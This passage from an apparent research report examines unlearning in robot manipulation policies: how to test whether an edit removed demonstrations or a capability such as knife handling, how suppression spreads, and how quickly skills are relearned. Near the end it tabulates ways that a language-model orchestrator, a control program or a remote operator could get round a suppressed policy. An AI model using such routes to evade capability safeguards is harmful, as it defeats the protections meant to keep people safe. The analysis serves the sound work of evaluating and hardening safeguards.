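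The table gives the distances for ACT in the robot's joint units. The rows follow a bad demonstration, starting before it leaves the correct path and finishing at its end. Gradient ascent ran for 400 steps and the other two edits for 200.

| Part of the demonstration | Floor | Unedited | Redirected | Fine-tuned | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the branch | 2.83 | 4.48 | 4.10 | 4.31 | 11.56 |
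| At the branch | 1.81 | 3.99 | 3.45 | 3.92 | 7.97 |
| Just after it | 2.01 | 13.25 | 7.21 | 12.23 | 18.68 |
| The remainder | 7.27 | 16.51 | 15.90 | 16.12 | 30.15 |

At the branch, the unedited policy's distance from the reference was 3.99, the redirected policy's was 3.45, and the floor was 1.81, so redirection closed about a quarter of the gap between the unedited policy and the floor. Fine-tuning closed about 3%, and gradient ascent moved the policy further from the reference. The floor differs fourfold between parts of the movement, so an evaluator who used one average floor could mistake the redirected policy's distance at the branch for ordinary variation.

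The figure of a quarter also depends on how many planned steps are counted. ACT plans 50 steps, but the arm carries out only 25 before it plans again, and the figures above cover those 25. Over all 50 steps, redirection closed 75% of the gap. A company could therefore triple its reported progress by including steps the arm never carries out, with no change in the robot's behaviour.

### Traces of the deleted demonstrations

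A policy usually predicts the recordings it trained on better than similar recordings it has never seen. A membership test uses this difference to detect whether particular recordings were in the training data. Li and colleagues computed the policy's average loss on each of the 30 bad demonstrations and on 10 others left out of training. Their score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen one of the 30 has a lower loss than a randomly chosen one of the 10. A score of 1 means the loss separates the two groups perfectly. If the policy kept no trace of the bad demonstrations, the expected score would be 0.5, but with only 10 unseen demonstrations the retrained ACT policies averaged 0.639, so the researchers used that as the baseline.

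AUC depends only on the order of the losses, so it would not change if an edit multiplied every loss by ten. The researchers therefore also divided each policy's loss on the bad demonstrations by the loss of the retrained policies. A ratio below 1 indicates that the policy still remembers the demonstrations. A ratio well above 1 means that it predicts them worse than a policy that never saw them, which shows that somebody edited it.

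| ACT policy | AUC | Loss relative to retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.639 | 1 |
| Unedited | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Redirected | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 0.650 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent, 300 steps | 0.557 | 1.59 |
| Gradient ascent, 400 steps | 0.533 | 1.83 |

The redirected policy's actions came closest to those of the retrained policy, but the test still identified the deleted demonstrations perfectly, because redirection works on only a small part of each recording. At the branch, which makes up 8.6% of the frames, redirection raised the relative loss from 0.26 to 1.07, almost exactly the retrained level. In the last part of the demonstrations it raised the relative loss only from 0.17 to 0.20, so the average over the whole recording still distinguished the redirected policy from the retrained one.

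The effects of gradient ascent varied with the starting policy, so testing only one would have been misleading. On the first ACT policy, it left weaker traces than redirection but produced worse behaviour. The researchers then repeated the edits on two more ACT policies trained from different random seeds. Redirection again left an AUC of 1.000 on both. The full run of gradient ascent left AUCs of 0.913 and 0.863, so its traces were still easy to detect. After 300 steps, gradient ascent had moved the new policies' actions towards the reference, whereas it had moved the first policy's actions away.

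### A joint test against 19 retrained policies

Li and colleagues combined the measures into a single test for ACT. Each policy gets three numbers: its distance from the retrained policies at the branch, the size of the logarithm of its loss ratio, and the difference between its AUC and 0.639. The researchers trained 19 references and computed how unusual each was compared with the other 18. They then computed how unusual the edited policy was compared with all 19, and

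p = (1 + n) / 20

where n is the number of references at least as unusual as the edited policy. The smallest possible value is 1/20, or 0.05, which is why the researchers needed 19 references. With five, p could not have fallen below 1/6, however strange the edited policy was.

All eight edited checkpoints in the test, and the unedited policy, got p = 0.05. The most unusual retrained policy scored 3.3, while the checkpoints scored between 16 and 57, with the redirected ones at the low end. Both their traces and their distance at the branch were far outside the range of the retrained policies. The test can show that an edited policy differs from retrained ones, but a policy that passed might still differ in ways the three numbers don't measure.

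### What happened on the arm

The researchers ran five versions each of ACT and π0.5 on the physical arm, using the same 20 starting positions for the cup each time. The people who scored the videos did not know which policy they were watching.

| Policy | ACT, successes in 20 | π0.5, successes in 20 | π0.5, average arm angle at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 20 | 19 | 15.1° |
| Redirected | 18 | 17 | 14.3° |
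| Fine-tuned | 9 | 18 | 13.8° |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 8 | 13.3° |
| Unedited | 5 | 2 | 11.3° |

The release angle explains most of the π0.5 results. The unedited policy consistently let go of the cup too early in its swing, as the bad demonstrations had taught it to, and it knocked the target in 17 of its 18 failures. In the redirected policy's three failures, the arm instead dropped the cup short. So the edit suppressed the unwanted placement, at least from these positions. The redirected and retrained policies differed by two successes, and 20 trials are too few to establish either that the edit was worse or that the two are equally good. For ACT, 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 70 to 97%.

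The edited policies kept other traces of the bad demonstrations that did not show in their success rates. The retrained π0.5 policy gripped the cup at nearly the same arm angle every time, with a standard deviation of 0.8°. For policies trained on all 130 demonstrations, edited or not, the standard deviation was between 5.8 and 8.8°. The edits corrected where the arm let go but left its angle when gripping as variable as before. All three edited π0.5 policies also scored 1.000 in the membership test, against 0.558 for retrained ones.

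On π0.5, fine-tuning on good demonstrations did as well as redirection, so the targeted edit was unnecessary. On ACT, fine-tuning restored much less. The experiments do not isolate the cause, though π0.5's pretraining may have made the correct placement easier to relearn.

These results come from a single cup task. The researchers tested one model at a time instead of alternating, so a change in the lighting or the arm during the session could have favoured some models. An equipment failure interrupted the trials of the unedited ACT policy for 29 minutes. Changes in the lighting or the arm are unlikely to explain differences as large as 2 against 19, but they could explain smaller ones. Li and colleagues have published a plan for a study that alternates between models over several sessions.

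### Where the bad placement did not appear

The unedited π0.5 policy placed the cup correctly from two of the 20 starting positions. The researchers conclude that whether the fault appears depends on the starting position, even with the same weights. If their benchmark had contained only those two positions, the unedited policy would have appeared free of the unwanted behaviour.

The policy made only one attempt from each position, so the two successes are not firm evidence that the starting position matters. A policy that placed the cup correctly one time in ten, wherever the cup stood, would also be expected to succeed about twice in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts from the two positions would help show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, a few starting positions in which the knife arm leaves the knife alone may be weak evidence about the edit.

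Starting positions also limit what the repair covers. Li and colleagues report that it holds only within the distribution of the training data, and that an arm already deep into the wrong movement can still continue along it. Their distances for ACT fit this. In the last part of the bad demonstrations, the redirected policy's distance was 15.90, close to the unedited policy's 16.51 and well above the floor of 7.27. The repaired arm succeeds because it avoids the wrong path early on. If a person bumped it onto that path, it would probably behave much like the unedited arm.

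### Loss without movement, and movement without loss

In the same study, no measure computed from recordings predicted how policies behaved on the arm. For example, fine-tuning moved π0.5's planned actions only 4.6% of the way towards the reference, yet success rose from 2 to 18 out of 20.

Diffusion Policy showed a mismatch in the other direction. Gradient ascent closed about 6% of the gap in forgetting loss, 32 times the 0.19% that fine-tuning closed, but the policy's actions did not change. There was hardly any gap in actions to close, since the unedited Diffusion Policy already differed from the retrained policies by no more than they differed from each other. This result therefore doesn't show that the edit failed to suppress a fault, because the unedited policy had no detectable fault on this measure. The researchers did not run Diffusion Policy on the arm.

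*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines whether an evaluator can miss a deletion even when the unlearning is exact. If the original and retrained models look alike on the chosen measure, an edit that did nothing will look perfect. The company should therefore first check that its original and retrained models differ on every measure it plans to use.

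A separate comparison by Li and colleagues covered 14 methods on a simulated task in which an arm picks up a can. Of the 240 demonstrations, 60 contained poor technique. Li and colleagues report that 13 of the methods cut closed-loop success by 68 to 101%. These are percentages of the gap between the unedited and retrained policies, not of the success rate. If the unedited policy succeeded in 30% of attempts and the retrained one in 50%, a cut of 100% would lower success from 30 to 10%. The detailed results fit the reported range for only nine of the 13 methods. Fine-tuning lowered success by 3.5% of the gap, and three methods from an earlier batch lowered it by 46 to 130%. All 13 methods still lowered success, while the remaining method, redirection, raised it by 12 to 33% of the gap.

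One of the nine methods, EU-k, brought the membership score to within 0.008 of the retrained policy's, the closest of any method tested individually, but it left the arm unable to do the task. The researchers then tried 32 configurations of the competing methods to give them a fairer chance, including some with an extra term that kept the policy close to the original. The best configuration still lost 31% of the gap.

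### Removing one person's corrections

These comparisons assume a fixed set of recordings. A household robot may keep learning from the people around it, which makes it harder to say what the retrained reference should be. Suppose one user teaches a robot to go through the lower of two gaps in a wall, and a second user corrects it later. The robot already heads for the lower gap by then, so the second user's corrections depend partly on what the first user taught. Deleting the first user's corrections leaves that influence in the second user's corrections.

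Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this with scripted users in two simulations, a two-dimensional delivery task and an arm with three joints. In most experiments, three users took turns over 12 sessions, and the policy trained further after each session. The target was the policy that would exist if one user had never taken part. They computed it by rerunning the whole deployment without that user, which is impossible with real people. They repeated this rerun with new random seeds to get their floor.

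Ordered replay worked when users took over control completely. In this method, the operator returns to the policy saved before the removed user's first session and repeats all the other sessions in their original order. The resulting policy's distance from the target was about equal to the floor, at 0.91 times the floor in the delivery task and 0.90 times on the arm. Training on all the remaining corrections mixed together in one pass left a distance of 1.30 in the delivery task.

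Pathak and Krishna then had every user correct the original policy, so that no user's corrections depended on another's. One-pass retraining still ended 1.30 floors away because it lost the order of training, in which the latest sessions affect the final policy most. Replaying the sessions in shuffled order also gave worse results. On the arm, however, making the corrections independent reduced the error of one-pass retraining by 26%.

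Ordered replay was less successful when users only nudged the robot. In that case the recorded correction is

a = (1 − α)·a_robot + α·a_user

where a_robot is the action the robot would have taken, a_user the action the user wanted, and α the strength of the nudge. At α = 0.3, 70% of each recorded correction is the robot's own action, which the removed user helped to shape. For nudges of 20 to 60%, no method that Pathak and Krishna tested recovered the target policy. At 30%, ordered replay ended 1.5 floors away in the delivery task and 1.69 on the arm. Even a version that knew exactly what each remaining user wanted hardly reduced the distance, because the removed user had also changed which situations the others saw and corrected.

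An operator might instead continue training with the remaining users. In one experiment, a removed user had taught the robot to use a gap that all the other users disliked. After eight more rounds of corrections, 15% of the habit remained because the robot was still training on the removed user's stored corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced the remainder to 2%. A robot arm could keep some of its knife habits for the same reason after its owner stops showing it knives.

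The networks are small, their inputs are simple, and the users are programs with fixed preferences. The differences are also small compared with the noise. Before any removal, the deployed policy was only 1.0 to 1.75 floors from the target, so the conclusions rest on paired comparisons over 20 random seeds.

### When the retrained policy can still pick up knives

Both studies tested whether an edit removes the effect of particular data, not whether it removes a capability. The cup arm was supposed to keep moving cups, and the delivery robot could pass through either gap. This is the test a laboratory needs if it had no right to use some recordings. The claim "cannot pick up knives" is about an ability, which the arm may get from more than one source. Yoon and colleagues state explicitly that unlearning should not suppress a capability that the retrained reference has.

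Recent policies acquire skills from data that nobody collected for the purpose. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor of π0.5 that folded shirts with a large two-armed robot, although no laundry demonstrations had been recorded on that robot. The policy had learned folding mainly from recordings of smaller robots. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for experienced human operators who were trying the task on that robot for the first time. Deleting every knife demonstration from one robot's records might therefore have little effect if another robot's records contain knives. Policies can also learn skills from videos of people. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a policy trained on robot data could place eggs in cartons but did not sort them until human videos were added to its training data. Only policies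 with varied pretraining benefited from the videos in this way.

It may be impossible to identify which recordings a policy learns a skill from. Ai and colleagues also found that π0.7 could do short tasks for which they had gathered no data, such as scooping rice into a cooker. They acknowledge that related movements may well occur elsewhere in their data, under another label or as part of another task. When they removed the 20% of their robot data with the greatest variety of tasks, performance on such new tasks fell much more than when they removed a random 20%. The ability to handle knives could similarly depend on varied recordings that contain no knives.

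The π0.5 reference in the cup experiment is also limited because it shares its frozen pretrained network with the edited policy. If that network had already learned something about knives, retraining the adapter would not remove it, and the edited policy could match the reference perfectly while retaining everything learned in pretraining. The membership test would not detect this either, because it checks for traces of particular recordings, and a policy can handle a knife without having memorised any of them.

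A retrained reference is still useful if the company first tests it with knives. If several retrained arms all fail in conditions where the unedited arm succeeds, the deleted demonstrations were probably necessary for the skill in those conditions. An edited arm that behaves like the retrained ones is then a much stronger result than one that only scores zero. The retrained arms can also serve as the model that never had the capability, which DeepMind's standard for removal requires. But if the retrained arms pick up knives, deleting the demonstrations is not enough to prevent the skill. The company would then need an edit that makes its arm behave differently from the reference, and a close match would be evidence against the claim on the box.

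## Tests of spread to similar tasks and of recovery

Even if the edited arm behaves just like one that never saw the knife demonstrations, the company still doesn't know what the arm will do with a bread knife in a drawer, or with the steel knife after the owner trains the arm further. To measure spread, the company runs the edited checkpoint, without further edits, on related tasks that played no part in the original edit, and checks whether the suppression carries over. To measure recovery, it retrains the checkpoint on the suppressed task and counts the training steps and demonstrations needed to bring the skill back.

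### Why an edit might spread or stay put

The case for spread is that different tasks use the same weights. Let L_A and L_B be the policy's losses on demonstrations of tasks A and B, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of those losses. If an edit raises the loss on A by moving the weights a small step η along g_A, the loss on B changes by about

η·(g_A · g_B) = η·‖g_A‖·‖g_B‖·cos(g_A, g_B)

If the policy uses the same weights in the same way for both tasks, the cosine is close to 1 and the policy gets worse at B along with A. If it uses different weights, the cosine is close to 0 and its performance on B hardly changes. This explains why spread should weaken as tasks become less alike, though the approximation holds only for small steps and a higher loss doesn't always mean fewer successes.

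Suppression may not spread to similar tasks, because an edit can make the arm fail a task in many ways, and the easiest may be to break the link between one instruction or scene and a skill that stays intact. π0.5 already seems to use instructions largely to look up movements, so breaking one such link could be enough. The retain loss makes this outcome more likely, because it protects the skills that handling spoons and knives have in common.

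The two accounts make different predictions, and general damage to the policy makes a third:

| What the edit changed | Steel knife on the counter (edited task) | Bread knife in a drawer (near neighbour) | Opening a cupboard (distant task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representation that knife tasks share | Fails | Fails, or succeeds less often | Little change |
| The link from one instruction or scene | Fails | Little change | Little change |
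| General control of the arm | Fails | Fails | Fails, or succeeds less often |

If the edited arm fails the bread knife task but can still do the cupboard task, the edit was broad and the arm is not broken. If it can still do the bread knife task, the edit was narrow. These conclusions hold only if the arm could do all three tasks before the edit.

### Forgetting one environment out of twenty

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, using agents that learn by trial and error. The agents trained in 20 environments with the same moves but different layouts. In the simplest setting, a grid world, the agent moved up, down, left or right to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. Other settings were a simulated home and a three-dimensional maze.

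The researchers define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it, and acknowledge that this departs from the usual standard of matching a retrained model. Let Q_π(s) be the list of total rewards that an agent with policy π expects from each possible move in state s. Unlearning replaces π with a policy π′ that minimises

E_u‖Q_π′(s)‖∞ + E_r‖Q_π′(s) − Q_π(s)‖∞

where E_u averages over states in the environment to forget, E_r averages over states elsewhere, and ‖·‖∞ picks out the largest entry in size. The left-hand term shrinks the expected rewards towards zero, which presumably leaves the agent with little reason to prefer one move to another. The right-hand term holds its expectations steady everywhere else.

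In the *decremental* method, the agent collects experience by moving at random through the environment, then trains on it with the loss above. The *poisoning* method instead alters the environment, for example by adding false obstacles, and trains the agent in the altered version. A second learning program chooses the alterations and is rewarded for changing the agent's behaviour in that environment while keeping its performance high in the others.

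In the grid world, the decremental method raised the agent's average number of steps in the forgotten environment from 19.3 to 55.8 and lowered its reward there from −44 to −273.5. Performance in the other environments changed little, though the decremental method slightly disrupted it in a few of them and poisoning did not. The researchers also tested a film recommender that treated each user as an environment. Its accuracy for the forgotten user fell from 92% to 69% with the decremental method and to 64% with poisoning, but stayed at about 91% for everyone else.

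Retraining without the chosen environment left the agent's performance there nearly unchanged. The agent had learned in the other environments to avoid obstacles and head for the target, and those rules also worked in the omitted one. By Ye and colleagues' definition, retraining therefore does not count as forgetting. A company that retrained a robot arm without knife tasks would have the same problem if the arm could still pick up knives.

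They also tested the edited agents in five environments that no agent had trained in, and the agents still performed well. Editing had made them bad at navigating one layout but left them good at navigating new ones, as the link account predicts. This achieved their aim of protecting the privacy of the forgotten environment's owner, but it would be a failure for a claim like "cannot pick up knives".

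The definition has another weakness for physical robots, because performing a task badly is different from not attempting it. In a simulated aircraft landing, collisions with obstacles tripled after unlearning by either method. A robot arm that has become bad at handling knives might still pick one up and drop it.

### What happened in a near copy

The five new environments were only as similar to the forgotten one as the training environments were to each other. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Duplication*, studied a much closer match. They imagined an attacker who makes a near copy of somebody else's environment, gets a developer to train an agent on both, and then demands that the developer make the agent forget the copy. To build the copy, they trained a generator to change how the environment responds to the agent's moves while keeping the agent's total reward about the same.

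The table gives average rewards in the grid world before and after the agent forgot the copy.

| Environment | Before | Retrained | Decremental | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten copy | 53.4 | 52.1 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| The similar original | 53.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 48.7 |
| Remaining environments | 53.9 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 53.5 |
| New test environment | 48.4 | 44.1 | 43.2 | 45.3 |

With the decremental method, the reward in the similar environment fell 61% as much as in the forgotten one. With poisoning, it fell 43% as much. The researchers repeated the test with a different learning algorithm and with two forgotten environments at once, and across the six comparisons the share ranged from 35 to 61%. The reward in the remaining environments barely fell. This supports the shared-representation account, at least for very similar environments.

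Results from the new test environment are harder to interpret. Reward there fell by 5.2 with the decremental method, but it also fell by 4.2 after retraining, so little of the drop may come from the edit spreading to a more distant task. The tables also give no margins of error. Ye and colleagues used small networks with simple moves, and an edit to a VLA could spread either more widely or less widely.

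### When spread is wanted

In the attack, the attacker demands that the agent forget one environment so that the effect spreads to another, which belongs to a victim, and the agent does worse there. The knife company needs spread for the claim on the box to be true, since nobody can include every blade in the forget set. An edit against the steel knife also has to work on the bread knife, the scissors and the box cutter, even if they aren't in that set.

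The same mechanism can also impair the policy's handling of the spatula. The company groups objects by whether they can cut someone, but the policy probably represents them as similar based more on shape, position and the movement required. A spatula lying in the knife's usual place may be closer to the forget set than a pair of scissors. If so, an edit that spreads far enough to cover scissors will also impair handling of the spatula.

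Language models show a similar pattern. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how far each example that a model was supposed to keep lay from the forget set in the model's internal representations. The closer examples lost more after unlearning, so the researchers gave them more weight in the training that preserves knowledge. VLA-Forget's boundary set serves a related purpose for robots.

Protecting neighbours in this way limits side effects, but it can also keep the suppression from spreading to all the tasks a broad claim covers. If the company trains the arm hard to keep handling spatulas, butter spreaders and cake slices, it may also preserve the handling of knives that the forget set missed, because the tasks are so similar. A test of spread must therefore include both forbidden neighbours, such as bread knives, and permitted ones, such as spatulas. A drop in performance on the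 forbidden neighbours supports the claim only if it is clearly larger than the drop on the permitted ones.

Researchers don't know how quickly spread fades as tasks become less similar. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes quantifying the relationship between forgetting and task similarity as an open problem for agents that learn from rewards. Until researchers solve it, the company can't infer from a failure with bread knives that the arm will also fail with scissors.

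### How quickly robot policies regain a lost skill

Most of the evidence on recovery in VLAs comes from continual learning, in which a policy learns tasks one after another and tends to get worse at the earlier ones. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), researchers trained π0 on one LIBERO task and then another, which lowered its success on the first. They then took the vision-language part of the policy as it stood after the second task, retrained on the first, and counted the steps needed to return to the earlier peak success. They did the same with a small policy that had no pretraining.

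The table gives those steps as a percentage of the original training.

| Suite | π0 | Small policy without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 6.6 | 136 |
| Object | 6.7 | 180 |
| Goal | 6.2 | 33 |
| Long | 10.5 | 187 |

π0 needed between a sixteenth and a tenth of its original training. In three suites the small policy needed more training than the first time, so it had apparently lost the skill and π0 had not. A benchmark score taken before the retraining would have shown a large drop for both.

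The researchers also combined parts of π0 from before and after training on the later task. Success on the earlier task fell more when they paired the newer vision-language part with the older action part than when they did the reverse. So most of the loss came from changes in how the policy represented images and instructions, rather than in the part that generates movement. This fits the link account and helps explain the fast recovery, since the policy had to reconnect an existing movement more than learn a new one.

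These figures measure training steps rather than demonstrations. The researchers retrained with the full data for each task, which in LIBERO means about 50 demonstrations. It is unknown whether five would have been enough, which matters because collecting demonstrations is the part that takes an owner's time. The skill loss was also an accidental result of learning a new task, and an edit designed to suppress a skill might damage it more thoroughly.

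π0's resistance to forgetting depended on rehearsal, meaning that the researchers mixed stored data from old tasks into the training on new ones. Without it, success on earlier tasks in the Object suite fell by about 70 percentage points on average. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, saw similarly heavy losses on physical arms. They trained π0.5 on five single-arm tasks in turn, with 500 demonstrations of each. By the end it scored 20 out of 100 on the first task and 0 on the second, although policies trained on those tasks alone had scored 100 and 97.5.

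A small amount of rehearsal prevented most of this loss. When Zhu and colleagues stored one demonstration per task (0.2% of the total), performance on earlier tasks fell by about 9 points on average, compared with 81 without rehearsal. With ten per task, there was no average loss. These results don't measure recovery, because keeping a skill is easier than restoring one, but they suggest that a few stray knife recordings in a routine software update could affect it.

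Zhu and colleagues also doubt that results on simulated benchmarks show how well VLAs retain skills in general. Developers often include those benchmarks in the pretraining data, so a policy that seems to remember a task may be reviving what it memorised in pretraining. Fast recovery could have the same cause. An arm might regain its skill with knives as quickly as π0 did if its pretraining included many knives, but take longer if knives appeared only in the deleted demonstrations.

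### Leaving the data out or editing afterwards

Researchers can measure recovery more thoroughly in language models than in robots, because they can train small models from scratch with and without the unwanted material, and retraining needs only text and computer time. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compare filtering the data before training with adding safeguards afterwards.

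The researchers wanted models that lacked certain specialised biology knowledge, as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, then used a small classifier to select which of them to remove. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each and tested them on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject.

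The filtered models did about as well as the best existing safeguards at keeping the knowledge out of ordinary answers, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When they trained the models on the missing subject, the filtered models showed substantial resistance to learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps or fewer undid such safeguards.

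A test without retraining would have rated filtering and later safeguards about equally. The retraining used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of what the models saw in their original training, so a more determined effort might still teach a filtered model the subject.

### Identical behaviour and different relearning

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a perfect edit could match filtering. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and a second, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the difference was close to zero. The edited model then behaved, in effect, just like a retrained one.

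Next they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The edited model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. They also trained a network, starting from random weights, to copy the same oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The results were the same when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division and the skill to keep was addition and subtraction.

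All three models behaved almost identically before the extra training, so the difference must have come from what remained in the weights. Comparing a model's behavior with that of a retrained reference can therefore miss a capability that remains in the weights. Even if the knife company's edited arm matched its retrained arms in every rollout, it might relearn knives from far fewer demonstrations than they would, and so fail DeepMind's standard for removal.

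The experiment also suggests distillation as a remedy, which means training another network to copy a model's outputs. Developers already use it to make models smaller. Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed a skill with each of three ordinary unlearning methods and then distilled each result into a fresh network. The fresh networks relearned the skill more slowly than the edited models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the original edit was poor. This happened with one method, which left a model with 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it was meant to keep and 6.8% on the arithmetic it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method.

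Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it by distillation. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 nothing of the old model remains. Higher values made relearning slower but the repair more costly. At the strongest setting on the language and arithmetic tasks, the result was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60 to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

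A company that has to shrink its policy for a household robot might make the suppression last longer by distilling the edited policy into a smaller, fresh network. Storing the edited weights with fewer bits can partly undo the suppression. But the new network would have to copy everything else the edited policy does, including how it recovers from its own mistakes, and Lee, Foote and colleagues tested only language models.

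### Recovery without further training

Some capabilities return without any change to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing biology when it appeared in the prompt, for instance as search results. A safeguard added after training helped against this, so it complements filtering. But no defence they tried withstood further training combined with relevant text in the prompt.

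*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports a similar effect from stored memory. Researchers applied three unlearning methods to language models and then gave each model access to a persistent memory. For one model, the average score on the material it was meant to forget rose from 19.9% to 26.5%, a recovery that testing the weights alone would not have detected. The size of the effect differed between models.

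### What carries over from text to robots

The fast recovery of π0 suggests that VLAs, too, can quickly relearn behaviour they no longer show. The finding that models with different weights can behave identically probably also applies to VLAs, because a robot policy has many more weights than any set of rollouts can determine.

The advantage of filtering may be smaller for robots. A model trained without specialised biology has to learn many separate facts to acquire it. A VLA trained without knife demonstrations would already have learned most of the movements from handling spoons, and its vision-language network would probably recognise a knife from pictures on the web, so it might need only a little training to combine them. Filtering is also harder for robots, because a blocklist can find the word "knife" in a document but not an unlabelled knife in the corner of a video.

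Relearning a suppressed capability takes more work for a robot than for a language model. An attacker can download text, but someone has to record demonstrations on a suitable robot, reset the scene each time, and check the result without getting hurt. This protects against people who have only the model's weights much more than it protects against the robot's owner, who already has the hardware and a place to use it.

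The number of demonstrations needed may also be small. Kadam and Parsa mention about 50, which would take about two hours to record at two or three minutes each. Some skills may need more, since Zhu and colleagues recorded 300 to 500 per task. One person could also record the demonstrations and share the files, and other owners of the same model would then need only the computing time.

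## Evidence from complete robot systems

An owner may be able to get the household arm to handle knives without retraining it. The edited policy is often only one of several parts that determine how a robot moves, and another part may supply the suppressed capability.

### The parts of a deployed robot

Many recent robots divide the work between two models, which *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) calls the orchestrator and the executor. The orchestrator is a language model that breaks a chore into steps, reasons about the surroundings and communicates with people. The executor is a VLA, which turns each step into gripper positions or joint angles. The humanoid robot maker Figure and Google DeepMind both build robots this way. Conventional programs often handle routine work such as mapping a room and avoiding obstacles.

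Some systems also rely on remote human help. Owners of 1X's NEO home robot can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) mention cleaning robots that worked in offices and on campuses for over six months but still needed a person to operate them remotely in many unusual situations.

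Suppose the knife company's edit has worked, and the policy does nothing when it receives "pick up the knife". Other parts of the system could still get a knife into the gripper:

| Part | Ordinary job | Way around the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that gives instructions | Words each step of a chore | Asks for "the long metal thing next to the bread" |
| Language model that can also send movements | Corrects the policy's mistakes | Replaces the policy's movements with its own |
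| Conventional control program | Moves the gripper to given coordinates | Goes to the knife's coordinates and closes the gripper |
| Remote operator | Takes over when the robot is stuck | Steers the arm to the knife |

Rewording the instruction still relies on the edited policy, so a more thorough edit could block it. The other three ways bypass the policy, so no change to its weights can block them. If the company saves the remote operator's sessions as training data, it collects new knife demonstrations.

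### Language models at the controls

How much a language model can add depends on its access to the robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave twelve general-purpose language models, including several versions of Anthropic's Claude, control of simulated robots. They used four kinds of interface:

- In direct control, the model chooses every small movement or motor force itself.
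- In programmatic control, it writes a program that reads the sensors and drives the motors.
- In reinforcement learning supervision, it designs a reward, trains a new policy and then runs it.
- In policy control, it gives commands to a policy that somebody else has trained.

The simplest tasks were balancing a pendulum, making a hopping robot move, and keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers. The researchers invented the pinball task so that it could not have been in any model's training data. On the pendulum and pinball tasks, newer models mostly started no better than older ones but improved much more over repeated attempts.

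In other tasks, several models wrote programs that balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, but none got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The models did better at steering a ready-made walking policy. On eleven navigation tasks, such as finding a hidden object or crossing a maze, the best combined score was 54 out of 100. On a physical four-legged robot, no model completed a loop of an office corridor.

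The tests closest to the knife arm used a simulated Franka arm and the 40 LIBERO tasks. Under direct control, each language model received camera images and force readings from the gripper and returned seven numbers that set the gripper's next motion. Across 200 attempts per model, success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the highest. The researchers then added a cursor, a small red cross that the model could move over the gripper camera's image to learn which object was there and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%.

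The cursor did not change the model or the arm. If a company measured 6% and then added a similar tool in a software update, it would be selling a system about five times as capable as the one it tested. Berman and colleagues therefore want evaluators to treat the level of access as a core part of the system.

Slowness in a language model offers less protection with an arm than with a walking robot. The models produced fewer than one command every two seconds, while balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 a second. The researchers therefore paused the simulator between commands when testing direct control of legged robots, but not when testing the arm, which can stay still while the model computes the next step.

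A low success rate is also less reassuring if the robot can keep trying. If a model succeeds in 5.5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%. A broken plate or a knife on the floor might end the attempts early, but a model that learns from its failures, as the newer ones did on the pendulum and pinball tasks, could have a higher chance of success than this.

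### Supervising a policy that fails alone

Berman and colleagues also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a VLA that can do the LIBERO tasks. The language model gives MolmoAct instructions, MolmoAct proposes each movement, and the language model accepts, adjusts or replaces it.

On the 40 standard tasks, this worked far better than direct control, but every pair did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. The language models often overrode movements that would have succeeded. Mythos Preview did this too often, so it scored below two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

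The researchers then built three new tasks from the scenes of LIBERO's Goal suite. MolmoAct alone could not complete any of them. Each language model supervised it for 36 attempts, 12 per task. The pairs with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct alone, but only the pair with Mythos Preview completed a significant portion of the new tasks. Berman and colleagues describe the overall gain from the strongest models as small. The evidence is also weak, because a single success is enough to beat a policy that scores zero. Four successes in 36 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 26%.

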